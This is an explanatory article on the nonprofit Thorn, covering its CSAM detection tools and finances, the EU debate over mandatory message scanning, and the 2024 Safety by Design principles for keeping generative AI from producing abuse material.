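# Thorn and the Safety by Design principles for generative AI

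## Thorn's origins and its detection tools, from 2009

Thorn is a US nonprofit in El Segundo, California, that builds software for finding images and videos of child sexual abuse. Technology companies buy the software to check what people upload to their services, and police investigators use related tools to search files they collect as evidence. In 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology, published Safety by Design, a set of principles for keeping generative AI from producing abuse material. Ten AI companies signed up that April and an eleventh in July. Several of the principles' measures rely on detection methods that Thorn was already selling.

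### Founding and leadership

The actors Ashton Kutcher and Demi Moore, then married, founded the organisation in 2009 as the DNA ("Demi and Ashton") Foundation to fight child sex trafficking. On 15 November 2012 it changed its name to Thorn and began to focus on technology's role in the sexual exploitation of children.

Many accounts confuse Thorn's formation in 2009 with its change of name in 2012. Thorn does so on its own website, where it counts its results from "starting our work in 2012". But its press release on the new name quoted the founders on their work against trafficking over "the past three years". A news report from the same days, The Christian Post's *Demi Moore, Ashton Kutcher Reunite for Charity Work*, carried the same statement and described the event as a change of name. Thorn's 2021 tax return, republished on Siviq's page *Thorn*, also gives 2009 as the year of formation.

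The founders turned to technology because they kept encountering it in trafficking cases. The 2012 release also announced a task force of more than 25 technology companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Google, so Thorn worked with the industry from the start, well before it had much to sell. All three companies (Facebook by then called Meta) signed the AI principles in 2024.

Julie Cordua has run Thorn since at least 2013, first as executive director and now as chief executive. Moore was president until February 2020, and Kutcher chaired the board until he resigned in September 2023. Sara Clemens succeeded him as interim chair and still held that title in April 2026, according to the board list in Thorn's *We're transforming how the world protects kids*. The board then also included Neelie Kroes, a former vice-president of the European Commission, and John Bennett, a retired assistant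 director of the FBI. Thorn had a little over 85 staff.

### Where the money comes from

Thorn took in $16.4 million in 2024 and spent $21.8 million, according to the tax data in Grantable's *Thorn*, a profile on a site for grant seekers. It has spent more than it took in every year since 2020. It could do this because donors gave or pledged $61.7 million in 2019, compared with $7.3 million the year before. Its net assets fell from $58.3 million at the end of 2019 to $30.5 million at the end of 2024.

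Sales have grown while that reserve has shrunk. US tax returns list fees for a nonprofit's own services, including software, under "program services". The returns collected in ProPublica's *Thorn*, a page in the investigative newsroom's database of nonprofits, show no such income in 2017. This income made up 12.3% of revenue in 2020, 20.3% in 2021 and 33.1% in 2022, when it came to $4.9 million. The share rose partly because donations fell, but the dollar amount also tripled in two years. The category is not broken down by product.

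Thorn's latest annual report, *2025 Impact*, gives unaudited figures for how each type of work was funded. Earned revenue paid for all of the work with technology platforms and 66% of the work on identifying victims. Donations paid for the remaining 34%, and for all of the research and "technical innovation". The technical innovation team built the grooming detector that Thorn added to its commercial product in 2025, so donations also support the product, even though the report shows earned revenue covering all of the platform work.

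### How the software finds abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means an image or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. The term has largely replaced "child pornography", which Thorn still used in 2012 and US criminal law still uses. A company in the United States that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, a reporting service run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC, a nonprofit with a formal role under federal law, passes the reports on to the police. US law does not require companies to search for CSAM, so most detection is voluntary.

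The oldest method is hash matching. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that a program computes from a file. NCMEC and similar bodies keep lists of hashes of files that reviewers have confirmed as CSAM. When somebody uploads a picture, the platform computes its hash and checks it against the list, so nobody needs to share the confirmed files themselves.

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, always gives identical files the same fingerprint, and the chance that two different files share one is negligible, so a match is about as reliable as the list it is checked against. But any change to the file, even to one pixel, produces a completely different fingerprint. Most copies that circulate online have been resized or compressed, so a cryptographic hash misses them.

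Perceptual hashes deal with this by describing how a picture looks rather than its exact bytes. A typical method shrinks the image, discards the colour, measures the coarse pattern of light and dark, and records it as a row of bits. The program then counts how many bits differ between the upload and each entry on the list, and declares a match if the number falls below a threshold. With a 256-bit hash, a resized copy might differ from the original in a handful of bits, while two unrelated pictures differ on average in about half of them. This tolerance creates a small risk of false matches, since unrelated pictures can have similar layouts, and a heavily altered copy can still fall outside the threshold. Thorn advertises its own perceptual hash in *CSAM Detection from Experts in Child Safety Technology*, the home page for its commercial product.

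Neither kind of hash can find an image that nobody has yet put on a list. This matters for victims because new material may come from ongoing abuse. It also matters for generative AI because each generated image is a new file.

Thorn uses classifiers to detect previously unseen material. A classifier is a model that engineers train on labelled examples, which in this case include real abuse material from what Thorn calls "trusted sources". It gives each new file a score estimating how likely the file is to be CSAM, and the operator chooses the score above which a file is flagged. Lowering this threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures. Hard cases might include a family's beach photographs, a medical image or a picture of an adult who looks young. Thorn also retrains its models, producing more than 220 versions across 15 projects in 2025, so an accuracy figure for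 one version may not hold for the next.

Text classifiers work on the same principle but score messages. Thorn introduced its text model in 2024 to detect sextortion (threats to publish someone's sexual images) and signs that an adult has access to a child. It trained the model on CyberTipline data, according to Thorn's *2024 Impact*. In 2025 it added support for Spanish and detection of grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse them. Text is probably harder to classify than images in one respect, because a single line, such as a question about someone's age, can be harmless or alarming depending on the conversation around it. The model can also miss coded or unfamiliar language.

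Because all these methods produce only suspicions, a person at the company would normally look at a flagged file before reporting it to NCMEC. A report can lead police to someone's home, and a classifier score is only an estimate. Review can also matter legally. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google had reported on a hash match alone, without any employee looking at them. Other appeals courts have taken a different view, and some companies automatically report matches with known files. The case for human review is much stronger for classifier flags, because nobody has ever confirmed what those files show.

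Reviewing files is slow and distressing, and some of what Thorn sells helps reviewers manage the queue. In July 2026 Thorn (2026) announced "context labels", extra classifier outputs on nudity, sexual content and how mature the person appears, so that reviewers can look at the most severe files first.

### Who uses which tool

Thorn's early product for the police was Spotlight, which helps investigators find children whom traffickers are selling for sex through online advertisements. Thorn counts the launch among its proudest moments, but neither the 2024 nor the 2025 annual report mentions Spotlight, and the emphasis has moved from trafficking advertisements to abuse images.

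Thorn's product for platforms, Safer, combines hash matching with classifiers for images, video and text. A company can run it on its own servers or send requests to Thorn's. The home page lists Vimeo, Patreon, Slack, Bluesky and the image-generation company Stability AI as customers, and includes a testimonial from OpenAI. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2025) describes the organisation's customers as companies that host uploads or take in text, including text typed into generative AI tools. AI developers can also run such tools over their data before training a model on it.

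Thorn gives the most detail about one customer, the GIF library GIPHY. Before 2021, GIPHY relied on user reports and removed about 100 CSAM files a year. It now screens one to two million GIFs a month with Safer, and according to Thorn its detection and removal rose by 400%, which would mean roughly 500 files a year. GIPHY has had only one confirmed user report since, which suggests that little CSAM was reaching the users who used to report it. This is more persuasive than the rise in detections, which could also come from more uploads or looser flagging.

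Investigators get the classifiers in a separate product, Thorn Detect, which Thorn launched in 2025. A single case can involve hundreds of thousands of files, which someone has to search for clues to a child's identity and location. The classifier sorts the files so that those most likely to contain abuse material come first. Thorn reports that 89% of investigators said the classifier saved them time. This is the closest either annual report comes to a performance figure, but it measures satisfaction rather than accuracy. Neither report gives recall, precision or a false positive rate for any of the tools.

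Thorn also surveys young people about their lives online, and in 2025 it surveyed 2,248 of them. In the survey it published in 2024, about one in ten minors knew of cases in which peers had used AI to make nude images of other children.

### Reading the 2025 figures

The following numbers are Thorn's own, from its two latest annual reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Files processed | 112.3 billion | 415.3 billion |
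| Suspected CSAM files | 4,162,256 | 5,303,413 |
| Hash matches | 1,979,406 | 1,458,545 |
| Classifier flags | 2,237,225 | 3,844,868 |
| Lines of text processed | 3,089,478 | 318,593,302 |
| Lines of text flagged | 3,184 | 1,369,024 |
| Companies using the tools | 60+ | 86 |
| Law enforcement agencies | 700+ | 1,046 |

(In 2024 the matches and classifier flags add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some files set off both.)

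Classifiers produced a little over half of the flags in 2024 and 72% in 2025. Most of what Thorn now counts as suspected CSAM is therefore flagged on a model's estimate, not because its hash matches a file that a person has already reviewed.

In 2025 the tools flagged about one file in 78,000. This rate doesn't measure the true prevalence of abusive files, because flagged files include mistakes, leave out whatever the tools missed, and can include many copies of a picture that goes viral. The rate also depends on the mix of customers. In 2024 it was one in 27,000, nearly three times as high, and the fall more likely came from new customers bringing in enormous volumes of mostly harmless files than from a similar drop in abuse. The rate for text rose from about one line in 970 to one in 233, in a year when Thorn added both a new kind of detection and a new language.

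The rarity of abusive files has an awkward consequence for classifiers, and one in 78,000 will do as a starting point for the arithmetic. It comes to 13 files in a million. Now suppose a classifier with 99% recall, so that it catches 99 of every 100 abusive files, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so that it wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand. These error rates are illustrative and are not Thorn's. Out of a million uploads:

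- correct flags: 13 × 0.99 ≈ 13
- wrong flags: 999,987 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one in 79 of the classifier's flags would be correct, even though the classifier sounds excellent. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0013%.

The tools in use may well do better than the example. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 415 billion files would have produced about 415 million wrong flags, but Thorn's customers saw only 3.8 million classifier flags in total, right or wrong. If the classifiers ran on every file, they wrongly flagged at most about one in 108,000. But customers may use only hash matching on much of their traffic, and the annual report doesn't give a separate count of files that went through a classifier, so the maximum error rate could be much higher.

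If investigators instead ran the same illustrative classifier on a suspect's hard drive with 100,000 files, 5,000 of them abusive, it would flag 4,950 files correctly and 95 wrongly. About 98% of its flags would be right.

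## Disputes over lobbying, leadership and conflicts of interest, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 the European Union has been arguing over whether the law should require messaging companies to run classifiers on their traffic, merely allow it, or limit it to particular suspects. Police who run a classifier on a suspect's hard drive already have grounds for suspicion, whereas a company that runs one on all its traffic checks everybody. Thorn took a side early while selling the kind of software companies would need if scanning became mandatory, and most criticism of the organisation stems from that combination.

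### The 2022 proposal and encryption

On 11 May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that its opponents call "Chat Control". Under the draft, a court or an independent administrative authority could issue a "detection order" requiring an online service to search its users' content, including private messages, for known and new CSAM and for grooming. Existing law allowed companies to search but did not require it, and Pfefferkorn (2023), in *EU Member States Still Cannot Agree About End-to-End Encryption*, called the new duty a significant escalation. The draft would also create an EU Centre to vet scanning technology and offer it to small and medium-sized companies.

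The Commission did not specify a technology, but end-to-end encrypted services such as Signal and WhatsApp had few options. The sender's phone encrypts each message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company cannot hash its contents or run a classifier on them. To obey an order, the company would have to give up the encryption or use client-side scanning, in which the app checks each picture on the phone before encrypting it and reports any match.

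Cryptographers objected that a phone that reports on its owner no longer offers private communication, and that whoever controls the list or the model can change what the phone looks for. The second worry had some basis. In July 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, told a senior Commission official that "other crime areas" would benefit from detection too, and the official replied that Europol should be realistic. Ana-Maria Cretu and Shubham Jain of Imperial College London showed that someone could covertly adapt a client-side scanner to recognise faces. The legal service of the Council, which represents national governments, warned of "permanent surveillance of all interpersonal communications". Some abuse survivors also campaigned against the proposal. Dorothée Hahne, who coordinates a survivors' group in Germany, told DW that people might no longer feel safe seeking help online.

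The Commission denied that it was proposing mass surveillance. Energy Daily quoted its spokesman Markus Lammert as saying there would be "no general monitoring of online communications", because scanning would start only after an authority's decision and would cover only images and links. Lammert was defending a later, narrower draft. The 2022 version also covered grooming, which a company can hardly detect without analysing text, and one order could apply to everyone who used a service.

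Thorn supported the proposal. Its chief executive, Julie Cordua, said that the EU needed a European centre and long-term legal certainty for detection, and thanked the responsible commissioner, Ylva Johansson. Thorn had earlier campaigned for a temporary EU rule, adopted in 2021, that let companies scan messages voluntarily. It had also opposed Meta's plans to encrypt its messengers, warning that the world could lose "99% of its intelligence on CSAM". That figure presumably reflects Facebook's share of all reports at the time. Because many reports concern copies of the same files, the figure is a poor guide to how many children the police would fail to find.

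### What reporters found about Thorn's lobbying

The first detailed account of this lobbying, Fanta's *Dude, where's my privacy?*, appeared on the German news site netzpolitik.org the day after the proposal. It drew on more than a dozen emails and sets of minutes that the site had obtained through freedom of information requests. Thorn presented itself to EU institutions as a charity, but its lobbyists repeatedly brought up its software. They told an adviser to Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, that Thorn had more than 30 clients and set its prices so that smaller companies could afford the service. In a position paper for Swedish diplomats, Thorn wrote that customers had used Safer to send 183,000 suspected cases to NCMEC since 2019. A Thorn spokeswoman confirmed to Fanta that companies could use its technology to carry out the new law.

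In September 2023, Balkan Insight published *"Who Benefits?"*, a larger investigation by Stavinoha, Fotiadis and Zandonini (2023). Le Monde ran a version the next day, *The EU Fight Against Child Pornography Stokes Fears of Widespread Online Surveillance*, which the European Press Prize has republished. The reporters had obtained a letter that Johansson sent to Cordua a few days before presenting the proposal. Johansson wrote that Thorn had helped provide evidence that "served as the basis to draft this proposal", and asked it to help make the launch a success.

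Afterwards, Thorn offered to help prepare communication material and to provide expertise for the EU Centre's database, and the Commission repeatedly helped Thorn get into meetings attended by national ministers. Thorn paid the lobbying firm FGS Global more than €600,000 for 2022, roughly an eighth of what Thorn earned from its services that year.

Critics of the proposal had much less access. According to the Le Monde version, Johansson never received European Digital Rights, an association of civil liberties groups. Arda Gerkens, who ran the Dutch abuse hotline Offlimits until September 2023, invited Johansson to visit, but she did not come. The hotline's staff assess reported abuse images, so Gerkens's complaint is hard to dismiss as a privacy lobby's grievance. Johansson did not respond to the reporters' requests for an interview. In November 2021, she had said that privacy advocates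 sounded "very loud" and that someone had to speak for the children.

It is harder to show that Thorn lobbied to create demand for its products. Gerkens said that groups like Thorn pushed for the law partly "because they have a commercial interest in doing so". Pixel Envy's *CSAM Detection Organizations Are Like Any Other Business* quotes Balkan Insight as writing that Thorn sells its tools "for a profit". Thorn disputed this in Meyer's 2023 Fortune article, *Thorny questions hit European Commission over proposal for surveillance of uploads*, saying that Safer generated no profits, that donations still covered the rest of its costs, and that it was making its "unique" technical expertise available to policymakers. Johansson's office did not respond to Meyer.

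Even if Thorn is right about its profits, it can still have a commercial interest. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but more sales would let Thorn hire more people and depend less on donors, and it has been drawing down its reserves since 2020. The Commission refused to give the reporters Cordua's answer to Johansson's letter and a one-page policy paper after Thorn argued that disclosure would harm its "commercial interest". This is a standard ground for withholding documents under EU law, so the wording may be partly a lawyer's choice. It is still awkward, because Thorn's entry in the EU lobby register lists it as a charity.

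Thorn's financial interest in mandatory detection doesn't prove that this interest drove its lobbying. Thorn was set up to fight child exploitation and would plausibly have supported mandatory detection even with nothing to sell. The evidence also doesn't point to large European earnings. Follow the Money's *How Ashton Kutcher's 'non-profit start-up' makes millions from the EU's fight* (2023) described "blurred boundaries" between Thorn's charitable image and its business, but the public buyer named in the Le Monde version is the US Department of Homeland Security, which spent $4.3 million on Thorn's licences from 2018 to 2023. Europol later said that it had never bought a Thorn product. The European gain would have come mainly from a law that the EU hasn't passed, and Thorn would have had to share that gain with other suppliers.

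The reporters also found that the Oak Foundation, an American charity, had given at least €24 million since 2019 to members of a coalition that supported the proposal, including $5.3 million to Thorn. The foundation said it supports organisations advocating new policies that could set a precedent for other governments. In October 2023 civil society groups cited the Balkan Insight and Follow the Money articles in an open letter, ARTICLE 19's *Concerns that Commission is giving privileged access to AI industry* (2023).

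The quality of Thorn's software was also disputed. In January 2024, Follow the Money's *EU-backed surveillance software for detecting child abuse has serious flaws, manufacturer admits* reported, citing lobbying papers, that the technology was less reliable than Thorn and the Commission had suggested. The Dutch government had already complained of many false positives in current tools. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute without published error rates.

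The reporters waited a long time for the documents, and obtained their first set from the Commission only after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, intervened. The Ombudsman also found maladministration in the Commission's handling of a request for documents about the legislation. Another Ombudsman case, 2219/2024/OAM, concerned seven exchanges between Europol and Thorn from February 2023 to May 2024. Europol had granted only partial access to its correspondence with Thorn.

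### Kutcher's resignation

Ashton Kutcher, Thorn's most famous lobbyist, resigned as its chairman on 14 September 2023, before Balkan Insight published. He had discussed the fight against child abuse with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in a video call in November 2020, and had addressed lawmakers in Brussels in March 2023. His resignation followed an outcry over a letter he had written to a Los Angeles judge, asking for leniency for Danny Masterson, a former co-star whom a jury had convicted of raping two women. Kutcher presented the resignation as his own decision, while Meyer wrote that Thorn had "ejected" him. The affair was unrelated to the lobbying, but it was especially damaging for an organisation that works on behalf of victims of sexual abuse.

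### Two moves from Europol to Thorn

In the same month, journalists reported that two former Europol staff had joined Thorn. One left Europol at the end of 2021 and immediately became a Thorn employee. The other left in 2022 and joined Thorn's board in 2023. Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the scanning proposal, complained to the Ombudsman in October 2023.

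Under the EU's staff rules, officials who want to take a job within two years of leaving must declare it. Their institution can forbid the move or attach conditions if the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict, or appear to conflict, with the institution's legitimate interests.

The first official told Europol of the planned move about two months before starting at Thorn. He worked on matters directly related to Thorn's interests and, according to public information, led the team in that field. A staff committee recommended approving the move with conditions. Because of what Europol called human error, the decision-makers apparently never considered that advice. They approved the move without conditions and left no record of their own assessment. Europol also took no steps to keep him away from matters that concerned Thorn during his remaining weeks in the job.

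Europol argued that nobody had found signs of an actual conflict and that it lacked the legal power to restrict a serving employee on its own initiative. It also said the benefits to the agency and to abuse victims had outweighed the risk. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, rejected this defence in her decision in case 2091/2023/AML, dated 21 February 2025, and found that Europol's handling of the first move was maladministration. She had written in the European Ombudsman's preliminary findings (2024) that Europol should have barred the employee from lobbying for a period. The two years had run out by the time of the decision, so she made no recommendation.

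She accepted the outcome in the second case because Europol had recognised a possible conflict and set conditions. One condition ruled out contacts with Europol "for commercial purposes". Breyer criticised it as too narrow, since Thorn could still lobby other EU bodies.

O'Reilly's finding concerned Europol's conduct. She did not find that Thorn or either former official had broken a rule, and she did not examine whether the moves influenced the scanning law. Europol agreed to revise its procedures. From early 2025, it planned to use a new assessment framework that would let it transfer departing staff, change their tasks or remove their access to information. O'Reilly asked Europol to report back within six months.

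### Where the law stood in December 2026

While the permanent law stalled, companies relied on the temporary rule of 2021. The EU had extended it once, to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years. On 11 March 2026 the Parliament backed a shorter and narrower extension, to August 2027, which would exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. Talks with the Council then failed. On 26 March the Parliament voted down the Commission's version by 311 to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the rule lapsed.

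Thorn and more than 240 other organisations condemned the failure in a statement that Thorn published on 1 April 2026. In *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*, Thorn argued that the lapse was more dangerous than a similar seven-month gap in 2021, because offenders were increasingly using generative AI. It also predicted that new legislation would take 12 to 18 months.

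Thorn was too pessimistic about the timing. On 9 July the Parliament accepted a new temporary rule after adding an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Council approved it later that month. The rule took effect on 31 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament adopted amendments to extend the temporary ePrivacy derogation* (2026), so the gap lasted just under four months. The gap's practical effect is unclear because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had said they would continue scanning during it.

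The new rule, Regulation 2026/1881, allows companies to look for abuse material and grooming in unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028. Its recitals, included in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), call for the least intrusive technology available and as few false positives as possible.

The permanent law has changed a great deal since 2022. Negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content, and the Council no longer wants any mandatory scanning. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) and *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (anoni.net, 2026) describe the remaining differences over private messages.

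| | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory detection orders | Remove them | Keep them, but as targeted as possible |
| Voluntary scanning | Allow it permanently | Only for specific users, with prior approval |
| Material covered | At least nine countries want known material, new material and grooming; others want less | Known material only |

The row on material matters most for Thorn's business because detecting new images and grooming requires classifiers. If the Parliament prevails, European messaging services could not use Thorn's classifiers on private messages, even voluntarily. Newly generated AI images in those messages would then go undetected, so Thorn's commercial interest and its child-protection argument support the same position on this point.

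At the sixth round of political talks, on 29 September 2026, negotiators agreed only on the tasks of the EU Centre. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) cites a leaked German diplomatic cable as showing that by November the Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups. Ireland denied contacting the leaders.

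Both sides increased their pressure in early December. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, Breyer (2026) reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that children would be at risk without a prompt agreement, O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary rule will remain in force until April 2028.

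## Writing the Safety by Design principles, July 2023 to April 2024

While European lawmakers debated scanning private messages, Thorn also turned to the AI models that produce new abuse images. In July 2023, Thorn and All Tech Is Human formed a working group with AI companies to agree on safeguards. They called the approach Safety by Design, a term Australia's online safety regulator already used for products whose makers consider possible harm from the start instead of adding protections after something goes wrong.

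### The problem in 2023

The working group used the term AIG-CSAM for CSAM made or altered with generative AI, from wholly synthetic images to edited photographs of real children. It was still fairly rare at the time: NCMEC received 4,700 reports of it in 2023, compared with 67,000 in 2024, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026).

The group's paper, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Thorn, 2024), describes four harms. Police looking for a child in danger have to search through more files, some of which show no real child. Offenders can sexualise ordinary photographs or make new images of someone whose abuse is already on record, and children use similar tools to bully classmates. The group also argued that more material creates more demand, and that text models could give offenders practical advice.

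The claim about demand is the hardest to prove, because people who seek out such images may already differ from people who don't. Thorn soon dropped it from its public summary. In the July version (Thorn, 2024), the third harm was that AI lowers the social and technical barriers to sexualising minors, a claim that is easier to defend.

In December 2023, while the group was still working, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that abuse material had also got into training data. He examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion image links with captions. Developers had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on parts of it. Using hash matching and classifiers, Thiel found 3,226 entries that he suspected were CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. He thought 3,226 was an undercount, partly because many of the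 links no longer worked. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 links removed. Models trained on the old version stayed in circulation.

Thiel thought these images probably had some influence on the models, but that a model could also produce abuse material by combining what it had learned about children with what it had learned about sex. If so, removing every illegal image would not be enough to prevent this.

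### Who wrote the paper and who signed

Nine organisations appear as authors: Thorn, All Tech Is Human, Amazon's AWS AI, Civitai, Hugging Face, Inflection, Metaphysic, Stability AI and Teleperformance. Civitai and Hugging Face run model hubs, which host AI models built by other people, and Teleperformance is an outsourcing company that moderates content for clients.

The signatories were a different group. On 23 April 2024, Thorn (2024) announced that Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI had committed to the principles. That announcement did not include Amazon, but Thorn's July list includes it among ten April signatories and adds Invoke as the eleventh signatory. Teleperformance promised only to support its clients in meeting the principles.

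Only four of the April signatories (Amazon, Civitai, Metaphysic and Stability AI) are named authors. Anthropic's role is unclear because Thorn's announcement lists it among the companies that wrote the paper, while the paper lists it only among those thanked. Hugging Face and Inflection helped write the paper but are not listed as signatories. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft a month earlier, which may explain its absence. Hugging Face's absence matters more because much of the paper's advice concerns model hubs.

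The companies committed to the principles and to publishing updates on their progress, but not to each of the specific measures, or mitigations, that the paper recommends. The principles also leave room for judgement, for example by calling for hidden watermarks "as technically feasible". Meta added its own qualification, announcing that it would commit to principles "to be applied as appropriate".

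Thorn also had a commercial interest here, as it did in Brussels. The paper's lists of possible suppliers include Thorn's Safer software and red teaming service, along with products from Amazon, Teleperformance and several companies that did not help write the paper. It includes a disclaimer that the listings are not endorsements.

### Three principles and 23 mitigations

Each principle covers one stage of a model's lifecycle and has three sub-principles. The group uses "CSEM" to mean other exploitative content, such as sexualised images of children and grooming messages.

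| Principle | Sub-principles | Mitigations | Of these, "significant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | Source training data responsibly and keep CSAM and CSEM out; stress-test models during development; build in ways to trace generated content | 7 | 5 |
| Deploy | Protect products from abusive content and conduct; host models responsibly; encourage developers to take ownership of safety | 7 | 4 |
| Maintain | Stop services from spreading harmful tools; invest in research; fight CSAM, AIG-CSAM and CSEM on platforms | 9 | 7 |

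The working group rated the expected impact of each mitigation as "incremental", meaning a positive step, or "significant", meaning game-changing. It rated 16 of the 23 "significant" without measurements to support this, so the rating doesn't help much in choosing between them. The group also rated scope, which is more useful. A company can carry out a "narrow" mitigation alone, while a "wide" one may need several organisations to cooperate. For example, marking a report to NCMEC as containing AI-generated material is narrow and takes almost no effort, but it saves analysts from working that out themselves.

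### Cleaning and separating the training data

The group recommended that developers avoid sources known to contain abuse material, then check the remaining data with hash matching and classifiers. It also recommended that they remove what they find, report it where the law requires and tell the curators of any public dataset it came from. These steps make a model less likely to reproduce particular abuse images or to generate such material by accident.

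No detection tool catches everything, and nobody knows how much child sexual abuse material (CSAM) must be removed from training data to prevent a model from learning to generate more. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9% would be enough. Rebecca Portnoff, who led Thorn's data science work, was also a lead author of the 2024 paper.

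The recommendation to separate images of children from adult sexual content addresses Thiel's other concern. It is based on compositional generalisation, a model's ability to combine concepts that appeared only separately in its training data. A model that has learned from pictures of red cubes and blue spheres may be able to draw a blue cube. Similarly, a model that has learned from innocent pictures of children and legal adult pornography may be able to produce abuse material even if its training data contained none.

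Kale and colleagues demonstrated the effect with harmless concepts. They trained image models on pictures of people with blonde hair and pictures of people wearing glasses, with no picture showing both. Once the models had seen enough examples of each, they could generate blonde people wearing glasses. That threshold suggests that removing most images of one concept might help, but the test in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Cretu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) is discouraging. Kale and colleagues report that models in that test could still generate children wearing glasses after the researchers removed 94% of the images of children. Glasses stood in for nudity, and the real combination may be easier or harder to learn.

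The working group recommended full separation only for open models, presumably because the provider of a closed model can also block prompts and check outputs. It acknowledged that cleaning the training data too strictly could make a model worse at unrelated tasks. For instance, a model trained without pictures of children would do poorly at illustrating a school brochure. Removing adult content instead would affect most commercial users less, but a classifier would still have to find nearly all of it.

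### Marking generated images

Provenance is information attached to or hidden in a file that shows where it came from and whether AI made it. It is meant to help investigators recognise synthetic images quickly, so they can spend their time on children who need help. It doesn't prevent anyone from generating an image.

Metadata can carry the most detail. Under C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's origin and edits, a generator can attach the prompt and any input images to its output. The input images could be very useful to police when someone has altered a photograph of a real child. But metadata is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot does not preserve it.

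A watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels, so it can survive some copying and resizing. It usually shows only whether a particular tool made the image. Offenders can try to remove either kind of mark, and the working group expected a combination to work best. The group rated provenance as wide in scope, partly because hotlines and police may need access to each company's detection tool.

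Users of open models can switch off a watermark that the software adds as a separate step, so the group suggested building the watermark into the image generation process. But according to the project page for the 2026 paper *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, watermarks that are harder to erase tend to be easier to steal and forge. A forged watermark could be worse than a missing one if it led investigators to dismiss a photograph of a real child as synthetic.

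### Assessing models before hosting them

The group proposed a scale for image and video models, with the following advice for companies hosting them.

| Category | What the model can do | What the host should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It cannot generate AIG-CSAM | No restriction given |
| 2a | It can when a user explicitly asks | Withhold it until it has safeguards; if fixing it is impractical, let people use it only on the host's servers |
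| 2b | It can without an explicit request | Same as 2a |
| 2c | Someone has optimised it for this purpose | Refuse to host it, and remove existing copies |

Keeping a model on the host's servers lets the company filter prompts and prevents users from downloading the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Treating 2a and 2b the same way is a little surprising, since a 2b model could show an illegal image to someone who asked for something innocent.

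The group advised model hubs that cannot assess every upload to require developers to complete a child safety section in the model card, the short document describing a model, and to base their decisions on that section. This is a weak check because anyone who has built a 2c model has a strong reason to lie. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, surveyed 63,288 add-ons for image models on a large hub and found detailed training records for fewer than a quarter. Hubs can also compare uploads with Thorn's list of hashes of known abusive models, but these cryptographic hashes miss modified copies.

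The group acknowledged that automated detection produces false positives and recommended human review and a way to appeal. It also warned that a classifier might detect abuse of light-skinned children more reliably than abuse of dark-skinned children. The group's legal assumptions and suggested resources lean towards the Global North, so its advice could be less useful to companies elsewhere.

It constrains open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, even less. The group marked checking prompts and outputs, acting against users who break the rules, and showing warning messages as measures for closed models only. People who download a model can disable its filters or train it further, which may restore abilities that its developer tried to remove. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open models.

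### Testing models without breaking the law

Red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and assessing models before hosting them raise the same legal problem. The obvious way to test whether a model can generate abuse material is to ask it to, but making that material may itself be a crime. The working group said only that attempts "may implicate local law" and told companies to consult lawyers. But Suriyakumar and colleagues write that in the United States even an unsuccessful attempt is unlawful, whatever its purpose.

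According to Kale and colleagues, US hotlines may legally hold CSAM but not generate it, and AI developers generally may do neither. Only law enforcement may legally generate it for testing, and police forces might lack the money or expertise to do so. Some developers report testing harmless stand-ins, while others avoid such testing.

The 2024 paper offers two indirect approaches. A developer can test separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can produce adult sexual content, then infer the risk from the model's general ability to combine concepts. This is cautious, but it can't show whether a safeguard against the specific combination works. A developer can also connect the generator directly to a classifier, which returns a score without displaying an image. The tester doesn't have to see any images, but this approach relies on an accurate classifier, and a court might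 still have to decide whether the system had created an illegal image.

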